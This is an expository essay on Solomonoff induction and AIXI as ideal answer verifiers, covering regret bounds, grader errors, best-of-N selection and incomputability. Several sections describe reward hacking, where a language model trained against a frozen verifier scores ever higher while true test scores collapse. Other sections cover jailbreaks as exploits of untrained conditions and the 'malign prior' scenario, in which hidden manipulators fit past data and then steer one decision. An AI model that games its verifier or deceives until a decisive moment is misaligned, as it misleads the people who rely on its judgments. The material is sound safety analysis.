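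Sterkenburg, by contrast, argues that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out no computable method, because for any such method one can build a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation. He concludes that researchers would do better to study the particular biases of each learning method.

Sterkenburg is right that the mathematics doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and the accessibility argument isn't meant to show this. It supports preferring short programs on the grounds that their users have no better alternative available. It also gives more content to the advice to approximate the ideal. Once people have agreed on $U$ and put what they know on the tape, a method that does much worse than a program they could easily have downloaded is a poor approximation, even if it would count as a good one relative to some other machine.

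## Why would this be the most accurate verifier in principle?

If Solomonoff induction keeps receiving the true verdicts, no computable verifier can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits over a long run of cases. This follows from the regret bound, because judging answers is a form of sequence prediction. The bound applies to the total loss, so another verifier can still do better on particular cases.

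### Verdicts as a sequence

Suppose a school keeps a file of marked maths answers. Each entry has a task, a pupil's answer and the examiner's verdict, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. To judge a new answer, the ideal verifier adds the task and answer to the end of the file and predicts the next bit.

A verifier can be any program that reads the file and the new entry and gives probabilities for the next verdict. The tasks and answers are inputs, like AIXI's actions, so the programs don't have to predict them. The regret bound also holds for a mixture of these programs, so the mixture's total log loss on the verdicts exceeds any single program's by at most about the length of that program's code.

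Over a million verdicts, another predictor with a 10,000-bit code can therefore outperform Solomonoff induction by at most 0.01 bits per verdict on average. This is roughly the difference between giving the true verdict a probability of 90% and giving it 89.4%.

The bound is a theorem, but concluding that the mixture is the most accurate verifier requires further assumptions. One is that log loss is the right measure of accuracy. If we only count wrong verdicts, there is no comparable guarantee on arbitrary data, although the mixture makes at most $k$ mistakes if a $k$-bit rule determines all the verdicts. Another is that the examiner's verdict is what we want to know, which fails if the file contains wrong labels. The argument also covers only computable rivals. These include human experts if brains are computable, but a program that reproduced an expert might be so long that the bound would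 mean little.

### Two rules that fit the same file

Suppose only two rules fit every verdict in the file, with illustrative lengths of 8 and 10 bits. Under the 8-bit rule, an answer is correct if its final number is right. The 10-bit rule also requires valid working. So far, every answer with the right number has also had valid working. In the new answer, two errors in the working cancel out, so the final number is right.

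The shorter rule has four times the weight of the longer one, so the mixture gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 and "wrong" a probability of 0.2. If the examiner marks the answer wrong, the mixture loses $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. This one example rules out the shorter rule, and the mixture follows the longer rule from then on.

The regret bound also holds from any point in the file onwards, with the current weights in place of the starting weights. The longer rule has a weight of 0.2 after training, so the mixture can lose at most 2.3 bits more than this rule on all future answers together, down from ten bits before training.

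Developers usually train a verifier once and then freeze its parameters. If training selects the shorter rule and the verifier applies it with certainty, its log loss becomes infinite at the first separating answer. A verifier frozen with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 loses 2.3 bits on that answer, just like the mixture, but it loses another 2.3 bits on every similar answer. If a million answers include 10,000 of these, it loses about 23,000 bits on those 10,000, compared with 2.3 for the mixture.

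Freezing has another disadvantage even when no new verdicts arrive. Training compresses the file into a set of parameters before anyone knows which answer the verifier will have to judge. The file might contain a single earlier answer that misused the same obscure theorem as the new one, and the parameters may not have retained it. Averaged over the mixture's own probabilities, predictions from the parameters can never have a lower log loss than predictions from the full file.

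*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a real verifier on data of this form. In each of three rounds, a language model generated 16 solutions per problem, and each was labelled correct or incorrect. The verifier learned from both kinds and then ranked solutions to new problems without further training. Accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on programming than with earlier methods of self-improvement and verification. A frozen verifier can therefore be very useful without being close to the ideal. A maths solution was labelled correct if its final answer matched the known one, so the labels followed the shorter of our two rules. The ideal verifier would learn the same standard, because its task is to predict the labels.

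A language model with frozen parameters can still adjust its predictions to recent cases in its prompt. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work arguing that this resembles Bayesian inference. How closely it does so in a given model is an empirical question.

### Tasks that follow no law

The bound above assumes the tasks and answers are given. Plain Solomonoff induction instead predicts the whole file as one string, including the tasks and answers. This is a problem when the verdicts follow a simple rule but the tasks and answers don't.

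*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of sorting video files into colour and black-and-white. The rule should be fairly easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex. Solomonoff's convergence theorem bounds the total error by the complexity of the films and the rule together, so the bound is very loose here. If no computable distribution generates the inputs, the theorem doesn't apply.

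The regret bound for the whole string doesn't solve this, because a verifier gives no probabilities for the tasks and answers. Adding $M$'s own predictions for these inputs would give both predictors the same loss on them, but the combined predictor need not belong to the mixture, because $M$'s predictions are ratios that no algorithm can approximate from below.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied the problem by asking whether Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits of a sequence when each one repeats the odd bit before it. The odd bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable law, but a child would soon learn to predict the even bits.

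Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern that determines only some of the bits in a sequence, if its predictions are rescaled to add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches one at the positions the pattern determines, whatever the other bits are. Without rescaling, this can fail even when the pattern is simply that some bits repeat earlier ones.

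The failure comes from programs that stop. For a chosen number $n$, we can build a bad case one bit at a time. Whenever $M$ gives more than $2^{-n}$ to the string extended by some bit, we add the opposite bit. This must end because each step removes at least $2^{-n}$ from the string's probability. At the end, neither continuation has a probability above $2^{-n}$. But a program can carry out this construction given only $n$, so the string itself has a probability of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n = 100$, ignoring constants, the string has a probability of roughly $2^{-13}$, while each continuation has at most $2^{-100}$. Almost all of the string's probability therefore comes from programs that print nothing more.

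Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an endless sequence and write every bit twice. Without rescaling, $M$ keeps giving substantial probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the correct bit at even positions doesn't converge to one. Rescaling rules out an ending but never changes which bit is more probable, so a verifier that only answers yes or no would eventually be right with or without it.

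They left open how fast the rescaled version learns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that its total error can grow without limit, even if the correct verdict is always 0. For some sequences of inputs, the total error over the first $N$ verdicts is, for infinitely many $N$, at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log N}{\log\log N}.$$

This grows very slowly, from about 4.6 at a million verdicts to 7.5 at a trillion, using base-2 logarithms. The sum of the squared errors, however, stays finite. If a $k$-bit program computes the verdicts within a fixed time limit, the bound on this sum grows roughly like $k^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a 10,000-bit rule, $k^3$ is a trillion, so the bound is of little practical use.

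The inputs that make the total error infinite are as contrived as the adversarial sequence that $M$ always predicts incorrectly, and no computable source would produce them. The result therefore shows that the guarantee doesn't cover every input, but it gives little reason to expect trouble with real exam answers.

The case for the ideal verifier is strongest when the inputs are treated as given, which closes the gap. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if a $k$-bit program determines the verdicts, the mixture's total error is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant, for any sequence of inputs. Ignoring the constant, the total for a 10,000-bit rule is at most about 6,931, or an average error of at most about 0.7% over a million verdicts.

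### When the task is itself evidence

Predicting the whole file does have one advantage, because the choice of tasks can be evidence about the rule. A new task and answer shift weight towards the hypotheses that gave them a higher probability, even before the verdict arrives.

In the example, suppose somebody selects answers to test how well the verifier has learned the examiner's rule. If the examiner checks the working, one selected answer in ten contains errors that cancel out. If only the final number counts, there is no reason to look for such answers, and one in a hundred has them by accident. When the verifier sees such an answer, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become proportional to 0.8 × 0.01 and 0.2 × 0.1. This raises the longer rule's weight to about 71% before the examiner has marked the answer, so the verifier now expects the examiner to mark it wrong.

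If the answers are instead a random sample of what pupils wrote, and the pupils don't know the rule, finding cancelled errors isn't evidence for either rule. The verifier still has to read the answer to apply the rules, but it doesn't reweight them until the verdict arrives.

A verifier that treats inputs as given can still learn to use this kind of evidence. The mixture includes a program that reads the new answer, does the calculation above and gives "wrong" a probability of 71%. Not starting with that program therefore adds at most about the program's length to the mixture's total loss. Since predicting the whole file can make the total error unlimited, treating the inputs as given seems the better choice if only the verdicts matter.

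### When nobody marks the answers

People mostly need a verifier for answers that nobody has marked. This weakens the argument considerably, because the regret bound stays small only if the mixture learns from its errors. The bounds limit only the total error, so all of it could come after the last marked answer.

Suppose the verifier has to judge a thousand unmarked answers with cancelled errors, chosen in a way that reveals nothing about the rule. The mixture gives each answer an 80% chance of being correct. If the longer rule is true, all thousand are wrong, and the separate forecasts lose about 2,300 bits in total. Repeating the inference before each answer doesn't help, because there are no new verdicts to learn from. A joint prediction for all thousand answers would lose only 2.3 bits, because it would include the mixture's 20% chance that all of them are wrong together, which the separate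 forecasts don't show.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposes a different method for this situation. Given a finite set of items, some of which have labels, the method considers every way of labelling the whole set, discards those that contradict the known labels, and picks the simplest of the rest. The simplest labelling is the one with the lowest complexity when the items themselves are available as input.

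How well this works depends on which items have labels. Take the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and let the correct label be the first bit. If only the first eight strings have labels, all the known labels are 0. The simplest labelling probably gives 0 to everything, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin flips decide which strings have labels, the known labels will almost certainly include both values, and the method will probably find the rule. (With only sixteen strings, the choice of reference machine could still change the result, but this matters less for larger sets.)

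With random selection, Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the share of unlabelled items that the method gets wrong. If there are $n$ items, a small fraction $\theta$ of them have labels, and the true labelling has complexity $K$, the share is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K}{\theta n}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits and a million items, a tenth of them labeled, this is about 2%. The full bound contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.

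The chosen labelling agrees with all the known labels, so it can differ from the truth only on unlabelled items. If it differed on many of them, the chosen and true labellings together would give a short description of which items had labels. But a random selection has no short description, so there can't be many errors.

This suggests that people should mark a random sample of the answers the verifier will check, not just the ones that are easy to mark. Even so, the method picks a single labelling and doesn't show when another is almost as simple. In our example, it would accept the answers with cancelled errors, whereas the mixture would at least assign a 20% chance that they were wrong.

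### One long history or a fresh start

A verifier can likewise keep past cases in one long history, or start a new history for each case and look up the old ones on the oracle tape.

As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a fresh start limits a rival's lead in each case separately. That limit doesn't help if each case has only one verdict. Even if the rival's code is on the tape, a program still needs the code's address, which might take 70 bits. A verifier that always gives each verdict a probability of one half loses one bit per case, so a limit of 70 bits per verdict doesn't guarantee better accuracy than that.

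A predictor that keeps the long history can still adapt if the examiner's standard changes, because the mixture contains programs that apply the old standard for $n$ cases and a new one afterwards. Such a program is longer than one for the new standard alone, mainly because it must specify $n$, which takes about 20 bits plus some overhead for a typical number near a million. A fresh start makes more sense when each case is long, such as a proof with a separate verdict on each of several thousand steps, because the guarantee for a single case then covers enough verdicts to be useful.

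### What learned verifiers can guarantee

Learning theory also provides guarantees for verifiers that people train once and then freeze. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers that read a solution step by step and have to find the first faulty step, if there is one. They assume that the training solutions are independent random draws from the same source as the later ones, and that a finite class $H$ of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one. Any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training data then has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of training solutions is at least

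$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $m$ random solutions with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Multiplying this by the number of candidates gives an upper bound on the chance that any such candidate makes no mistakes. With the number of solutions in the formula, that chance is at most $\delta$.

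Let $H$ be the class of all verifiers with programs of up to 10,000 bits. There are fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ of them, so $\ln|H|$ is about 6,932. The formula requires about 694,000 labelled solutions for an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence. The mixture needs about as much data for a similar result on yes/no verdicts. If one of these programs determines the verdicts, the mixture's total error is at most about 6,931, which averages to at most about 1% per case over 694,000 cases.

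The learned verifier's guarantee applies to new solutions that nobody has marked, but only if they come from the same source as the training data. The mixture requires the true verdict after every case, but its guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing all the earlier predictions.

Balcan and colleagues warn that using a verifier can change where the solutions come from. If the verifier rejects the fourth step of a language model's solution, the model can replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The final solution is no longer a random draw from the original source, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

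They therefore define a stronger goal, that for most problems the verifier accepts no faulty solutions. The formula above still holds, with the number of problems in place of the number of solutions, if each problem has only a few correct solutions, the training data include all of them, and the set of possible reasoning steps is finite. Any solution outside the reference set counts as faulty, even if its reasoning is valid.

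If a problem has many correct solutions and the training data include only one of them, chosen at random, the verifier must be more cautious. Balcan and colleagues propose accepting a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. In the school's file, this would reject the answer with cancelled errors, because one of the two remaining rules rejects it. Such a verifier never accepts a faulty solution, as long as the perfect verifier is among the candidates. But the data it needs grows with the number of candidates instead of the logarithm of that number. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and the logarithm of two million is only about 15.

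## What would the ideal verifier still get wrong?

The ideal verifier, with unlimited computation, would make no calculation errors, but it could still misjudge an answer. The most direct cause is that it predicts the verdict somebody will record, and people sometimes record the wrong one.

### Learning the graders' mistakes

Suppose the school's examiner marks correct answers wrong when they contain unsimplified fractions, even though the exam rules allow them. Such answers make up 2% of the file. One program applies the exam rules and treats any departure from them as a random slip with probability 2%. Another program also encodes the examiner's habit, which makes it 30 bits longer.

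The first program loses 5.6 bits on each unsimplified fraction and 0.03 bits on every other answer, or about 141 bits over 1,000 answers. The second loses nothing, so it makes up for its extra length after about 212 answers, and after 1,000 it has about $2^{111}$ times the weight of the first. The ideal verifier will then predict "wrong" for the next unsimplified fraction with near certainty.

Irregular mistakes do much less harm. If the examiner misgrades a random 2% of answers, no short program predicts which ones, so the verifier learns the exam rules and gives the right verdict a probability of 98%.

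A stronger preference for simplicity wouldn't reliably solve the problem. If every bit of program length counted five times, the examiner's habit would add 150 bits to a program's weighted length. The exam rules would still score higher after 1,000 answers, but not after 1,100. The stronger preference would also suppress real exceptions in the exam rules, because nothing in the file distinguishes them from the examiner's habits.

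Recording better verdicts is more promising. Suppose a panel marks some of the answers again, and the file states who gave each verdict. People can then ask the verifier for the panel's verdict instead of the examiner's. If the panel never makes random mistakes, a single unsimplified fraction that it marks correct rules out every program in which the panel shares the examiner's habit of marking such fractions wrong. But if all the markers share the habit, the file contains no evidence that it is a mistake. The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses predicting what a person in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year. This would avoid careless mistakes, but not mistakes the person would still make after a year of thought.

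People can check the answers to some questions directly. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a small language model to write Python programs, using a learned verifier's score as the reward. Every 25 steps, they refitted the verifier to new labels for a tenth of the recent programs. At the end of training, the programs scored 0.397 out of 1 on real tests when the labels came from running the tests, and 0.288 when the labels came from another language model that judged the programs without running them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even test results are only a proxy for correctness, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests leave out.

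### Correct only while some condition holds

Even perfect labels can fit more than one rule. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and fails afterwards. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so no one can tell from the data which of the two the developers wanted. Goodman's "grue" has the same structure, since it means "green if already observed, blue otherwise".

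Suppose all the answers in the school's file are shorter than ten pages. One rule accepts an answer if its reasoning is valid. A second rule does the same for answers of up to ten pages and accepts every longer answer. If the extra condition takes 12 bits, the second rule starts with 1/4096 of the first rule's weight. The two rules agree on every short answer, so another million short answers would leave this ratio unchanged.

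The ideal verifier therefore gives the most weight to the plain rule, but there are many possible conditions. If 1,000 of them take 12 bits each and all reverse the verdict on a new answer, their combined weight is about a quarter of the plain rule's. The verifier then gives the wrong verdict a probability of about 20%.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If every water bird in the training photos is near water and no land bird is, "look for water" may be a much shorter program than any description of the birds, in which case the ideal verifier would make the same mistake.

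In reply, they propose asking what additional data or assumptions lead people to the better answer, and giving these to the learner. With accurate labels, one photo of a duck on a lawn would rule out the water rule. Putting background information on the oracle tape would also help, because a program could look up what a water bird is instead of describing one.

This works only for conditions that somebody thinks of. Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as introducing a new condition E. Developers have to cover every such condition, because an attacker needs to find only one. The verifier's remaining doubt can still serve as a warning. The same paper cites proposals to keep superintelligent agents from dangerous new actions by relying on the uncertainty that even Solomonoff induction must have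 in unfamiliar situations. A verifier that is only 80% sure of an answer can pass it to a person, but one that has given the dangerous rule a weight of one in a million will not.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

People often use a verifier to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answers differ from the training cases because selection favours answers that the verifier overrates.

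Reddy M and Karmakar measured this effect on 60 small programming tasks. In each task, a hidden program applied four operations in a row to a whole number, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it matched the hidden program's output. The learned verifier was a linear formula based on the candidate's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurred in it. They fitted the formula separately for each task, using 1,000 random programs with known scores.

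With a single candidate program, the average true score was 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, choosing by running the programs raised the average to 0.831, while choosing with the learned verifier raised it only to 0.104. The verifier's choices were better at around 512 candidates. Beyond that point, the verifier's scores for the chosen programs kept rising while their true scores fell.

The fall didn't recur in a larger replication with about ten billion possible programs, where the true scores from a simple verifier levelled off at about 0.19. A stronger verifier, built from decision trees, was still improving at 4,096 candidates, where its score of 0.357 was 59% of the score achieved by running the programs. Most of the failure in the first experiment may therefore be specific to very simple verifiers.

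Language models did better as judges of real Python code. On 60 problems, a weaker Claude model that read the programs without running them achieved 84% of the best available score when choosing between two programs and 73% when choosing among 32. A stronger Claude model fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The ideal verifier would have almost no trouble with the first experiment, where the linear formula failed because it can't run a program. Only 1,296 sequences of four operations are possible, so identifying the hidden one takes about ten bits, plus some more for the test inputs. A thousand labelled programs should contain far more information than that. The ideal verifier would almost certainly work out what the hidden program does, run every candidate and choose as well as direct testing does.

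The ideal verifier also avoids a more general problem with picking the highest score. When scores contain random error, the highest is usually too high, even if the scores are right on average. For each problem, Reddy M and Karmakar found which of 32 ordinary programs the weaker Claude judge overrated most. The judge scored these programs 0.53 higher than the tests did, on average. They then rescaled the judge's scores to match the test results better on average. Rescaling couldn't change which program scored highest, and it raised the gap for the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76, because the judge had underrated most of the others.

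The ideal verifier's probabilities already account for everything in the file and in all the candidates. If it gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, learning that this is the highest score adds no information, so by its own beliefs the chance is still 80%. Picking the highest-scoring answer can therefore do harm only where those beliefs are wrong.

This can still happen when no candidate is clearly right. In the earlier example, the verifier gave a weight of 0.8 to the rule that only the final number counts and 0.2 to the rule that the working must be valid too. Suppose the second rule is true and the problems are hard. One generated answer in 1,000 is fully valid, and 5% reach the right number through faulty working. With 100 candidates, the verifier chooses a valid answer if there is one, because both rules accept it, but only about 10% of problems have one. For the other 90%,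 it nearly always picks an answer with the right number and faulty working, and gives it an 80% chance of being correct. A random choice would pick such an answer only 5% of the time.

The remedy is to label the answers that the verifier chooses, since one correct label would settle which rule is right. In the small programming tasks, 150 labels for chosen programs improved the learned verifier more than 1,500 labels for random ones. Reddy M and Karmakar did not find this advantage on real Python code, where a single verifier had to cover all the problems.

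New labels still mattered a great deal when they trained a language model against the verifier. With a verifier they never updated, the programs' test score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed to 0.063, while the scores the verifier gave them kept rising. With a verifier they refitted to test results, the programs' test score ended at 0.397, not far below the 0.460 they got by using the tests themselves as the reward.

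As long as marking continues, the regret bound limits the ideal verifier's total loss from selection. But each verdict arrives after the choice has been made, so even one mistake may be unacceptable if the decision can't be reversed.

### Is the universal prior malign?

A limited number of mistakes would be much more dangerous if someone could choose when they happen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" in this way, because some of its programs contain intelligent beings who want to influence the predictions.

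The universal prior places no limit on running time, so a short program can simulate a whole world if that world's laws are simple. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. To make predictions, the program also needs an output channel, such as the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

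In some of these worlds, intelligent life might evolve and gradually gain control of its surroundings, including the output channel. The inhabitants might realise that their world is one of the hypotheses in the universal prior, and that people in other worlds use this prior to make important decisions. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, quotes a passage in which Christiano imagines them searching for such people, especially those whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the inhabitants' own world. They would make the channel print the data that these people have already seen, so that their program isn't ruled out. At an important moment, they would print whatever leads to the decision they want.

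How much this matters depends on the lengths of the programs, which nobody knows. Suppose an honest program needs 700 bits, 400 for the laws of our world and 300 to locate our data in it. The manipulators' program needs 400 bits for the laws of their world and 50 for the output channel. The manipulators find our data themselves, but they must choose at random among many possible targets. If they pick us with probability $2^{-200}$, this has the same effect as adding 200 bits to their program. Its total is then 650 bits, and it outweighs the honest program by a factor of $2^{50}$. If the probability is $2^{-350}$, the honest program outweighs theirs by a factor of $2^{100}$.

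Even with a bound of 700 mistakes, a verifier under such influence could judge a million cases correctly and then approve one harmful plan. The manipulators' program would lose its weight once the true verdict arrived, but by then people would have carried out the plan. If the verifier wrongly rejected a good plan, nobody would try it and the mistake might go unnoticed.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes the same point without the universal prior. In its example, a government facing demands from aliens asks an honest, superintelligent predictor whether the president would approve, ten years later, of having gone to war or of having given in. The predictor reasons that simulating a predictor at such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation itself. It judges that the simulators probably want to influence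 real decisions and probably have values similar to the aliens'. Such simulators would make the simulated president approve of giving in and disapprove of war. The predictor therefore predicts approval for giving in, even though the humans would easily win a real war.

Even if the predictor is right to think it is in a simulation, people need not think they are in one too, because their evidence is different. Matolcsi gives the example of a farmer on the border, who knows that farmers exist, whereas a simulation of the predictor that used little compute would leave farmers out.

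According to Matolcsi, the main error is that the government asked for a probability when it needed an expected value. Suppose the chance of being in a simulation is 99%, but a real decision matters a million times more than a simulated one. The forecast of approval then depends almost entirely on the simulators. Weighted by the stakes, however, the real case counts for 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 and the simulated one for 0.99, so the decision should depend almost entirely on what would happen in reality. This is a good reply, but it requires a verifier that reports the two cases separately instead of giving one overall probability. Matolcsi also concedes that the whole argument probably doesn't matter in practice for now.

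nostalgebraist objects that Christiano's manipulators couldn't know what to print. Nobody in a computable world can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole world is slow. The manipulators could therefore influence the universal prior without understanding it well enough to benefit, or understand the approximation without being able to influence it.

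A commenter replied that partial understanding may be enough, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without simulating it. nostalgebraist accepts that this may be possible, but points out that the whole argument depends on it and that the argument's defenders haven't shown it. That criticism seems right, because the manipulators would have to predict a distant world's important decisions, which is much harder than guessing whom a government will trust.

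In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. The universal prior includes no assumption that its data come from a predictor's sensors, so they could come from inside a star. An honest program therefore needs bits to specify the right place, while manipulators who care only about decision-makers get much of this information without using extra bits.

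Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions that the manipulators' world would have to meet. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other worlds and have enough computing power to simulate them, and they may also have to coordinate with manipulators elsewhere who want something different. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

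Background information would probably make manipulation even harder. With an oracle tape, an honest program could look up facts about our world instead of spelling them out, but the manipulators' program would still have to describe the laws of a world nobody here has seen.

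## Why can neither be computed, and what follows from that?

No program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions, because every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence and Solomonoff induction doesn't. AIXI can't be computed for a similar reason. Putnam first used the underlying argument against Carnap's search for a formal method of induction.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

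Putnam's adversary always picks as the next bit whichever one the predictor considers less likely, or a 1 if the two are tied. If the predictor is computable, the resulting sequence is too, because a program can print it by running the predictor's code in a short loop.

Laplace's method is easy to defeat this way. After $k$ ones in $n$ bits, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1. This is 1/2 at the start, so the first bit is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010..., has a simple pattern, but Laplace's method can't detect it because it only counts ones.

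Every repair to the method produces another computable predictor, which another simple program defeats. For example, one could average the method with the rule "alternate, starting with 1". The new predictor gives the first bit a 3/4 chance of being a 1, so the sequence built to defeat it starts with a 0, which eliminates the added rule at once. The full sequence is 01, followed by 10 repeated forever.

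After $n$ bits, the predictor has given the sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so its loss is at least $n$ bits, while the program that prints the sequence has no loss. No predictor can both be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg presents this result as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a universal predictor.

$M$ meets the first demand, so it can't meet the second. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in a few lines in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If $M$ were computable, a program of some length $k$ would print the sequence built against it. $M$ would then assign every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. But the construction keeps the probability of the first $n$ bits to at most $2^{-n}$, which is a contradiction once $n$ exceeds $k$.

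The argument applies to verifiers too. For every verifier that runs on a computer, there is a computable marking rule under which the verifier always gives the true verdict a probability of at most one half. No human examiner would follow such a rule, because it requires running the verifier before each verdict. But because such a rule always exists, no verifier that runs on a computer can learn every computable standard of correctness.

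### The link to the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in general. Like Putnam's proof, Turing's supposes that a decision method exists, then constructs a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the answer.

The halting problem affects prediction because a universal mixture needs a list of hypotheses, and no program can list exactly those that keep producing output forever. Putnam's argument also proves this, since a mixture over such a list would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, which Putnam showed no computable predictor can do.

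Sterkenburg illustrates the problem and its solution with functions on the whole numbers. If a program could list exactly the computable functions that always return a value, as $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, then $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would also be computable and always return a value. But $g$ differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2 and so on, so it isn't on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that return no value for some inputs. When $f_i(i)$ has no value, neither does $g(i)$, so $g$ can be on the list. Allowing semimeasures avoids the same kind of contradiction in prediction.

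### How close can a program get?

A program can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ to its estimate whenever a minimal program of $\ell$ bits has printed $x$.

Predictions are harder because they are ratios of two such estimates. In the earlier example, a 5-bit program and two 12-bit programs print 010101. Suppose the 5-bit program is slow. The two 12-bit programs reach the seventh bit first, and one prints a 0 while the other prints a 1, so the estimated probability of a 0 is 50%. Then the 5-bit program prints its sixth bit. This raises the estimate of $M(010101)$ to 130/4096, but the estimate of $M(0101010)$ is still 1/4096, so the probability of a 0 drops below 1%. When the 5-bit program prints its seventh bit, which is a 0, the probability rises to 99.2%.

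Such a quantity is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right value without any sign of when they have settled. No program can approach $M$'s predictions from below. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose such a program existed. We could run it on longer and longer runs of ones until its estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeded one half, which must happen eventually because $M$ learns to predict an endless run of ones. Since the estimate comes from below, the true probability would exceed one half as well. We could then put a 0 there, add ones until the estimate exceeded one half again, put another 0, and continue. A program can do all of this, so the resulting sequence is computable. But $M$ would favour the wrong bit at infinitely many places in it, which is impossible because $M$ makes only finitely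 many such mistakes on any computable sequence.

Leaving out the programs that eventually stop printing can produce a variant of $M$ that isn't even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show this by constructing a reference machine on which certain programs print a short string and then keep printing only if they pass an endless series of tests. Each test is a search that may never finish, so deciding whether such a program belongs in the mixture requires knowing whether all of its infinitely many searches succeed.

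No program can compute AIXI either, whatever the reference machine. To prove this, *On the Computability of AIXI* assumes that a program could and constructs an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would then be computable too, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its estimate of its future reward would sink towards 0. But the environment always fits the history, so AIXI would estimate the value of deviating to be at least $w$. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

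An agent that only needs a nearly optimal action, within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, has an easier task because it never has to detect exact ties. At every stage of the approximation, two buttons that are both worth exactly 0.3 look like two whose values differ only in the hundredth decimal place. The margin $\varepsilon$ can also shrink over time at any computable rate.

Computability also depends on how value is defined. For an infinite lifetime, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, which again requires knowing which programs never stop producing percepts. An alternative "recursive" definition counts every reward the agent receives before the percepts stop. With this definition, for every reference machine, *some* policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit-computable.

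| Object | How close a program can get |
|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | Estimates that only rise |
| $M$'s predictions, rescaled or not | Limit-computable |
| AIXI within a margin $\varepsilon$, recursive definition | Limit-computable |
| $M$ without the programs that fall silent | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI with an endless life, original definition, even within a margin | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |

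The table omits exact AIXI under the recursive definition because *On the Computability of AIXI* does not determine its level, though it shows that the level is at most one above the limit-computable.

The difficulty comes more from learning than from planning. If an agent already knew its environment, the environment never stopped producing observations, and the discount weights were computable, a program could find an action within any chosen margin of the best. The program might take an extremely long time, but it would eventually halt and output that action.

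### Answering before the estimates settle

Sterkenburg objects that limit-computability doesn't give anybody a universal predictor. A forecaster who runs the program for as long as possible and uses its latest guess still has to stop at some point and answer. If a program can carry out the rule for when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows that it isn't universal. If no program can carry out the rule, the forecaster can't follow it either, assuming that forecasters are computable.

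Ebtekar and colleagues use busy beaver numbers to describe how long one would have to wait for the guesses to settle. The $k$-th busy beaver number is the longest running time of any $k$-bit program that eventually stops. Anyone who knew this number could solve the halting problem for $k$-bit programs, because a program still running after that time will never stop. Therefore, no program can compute these numbers.

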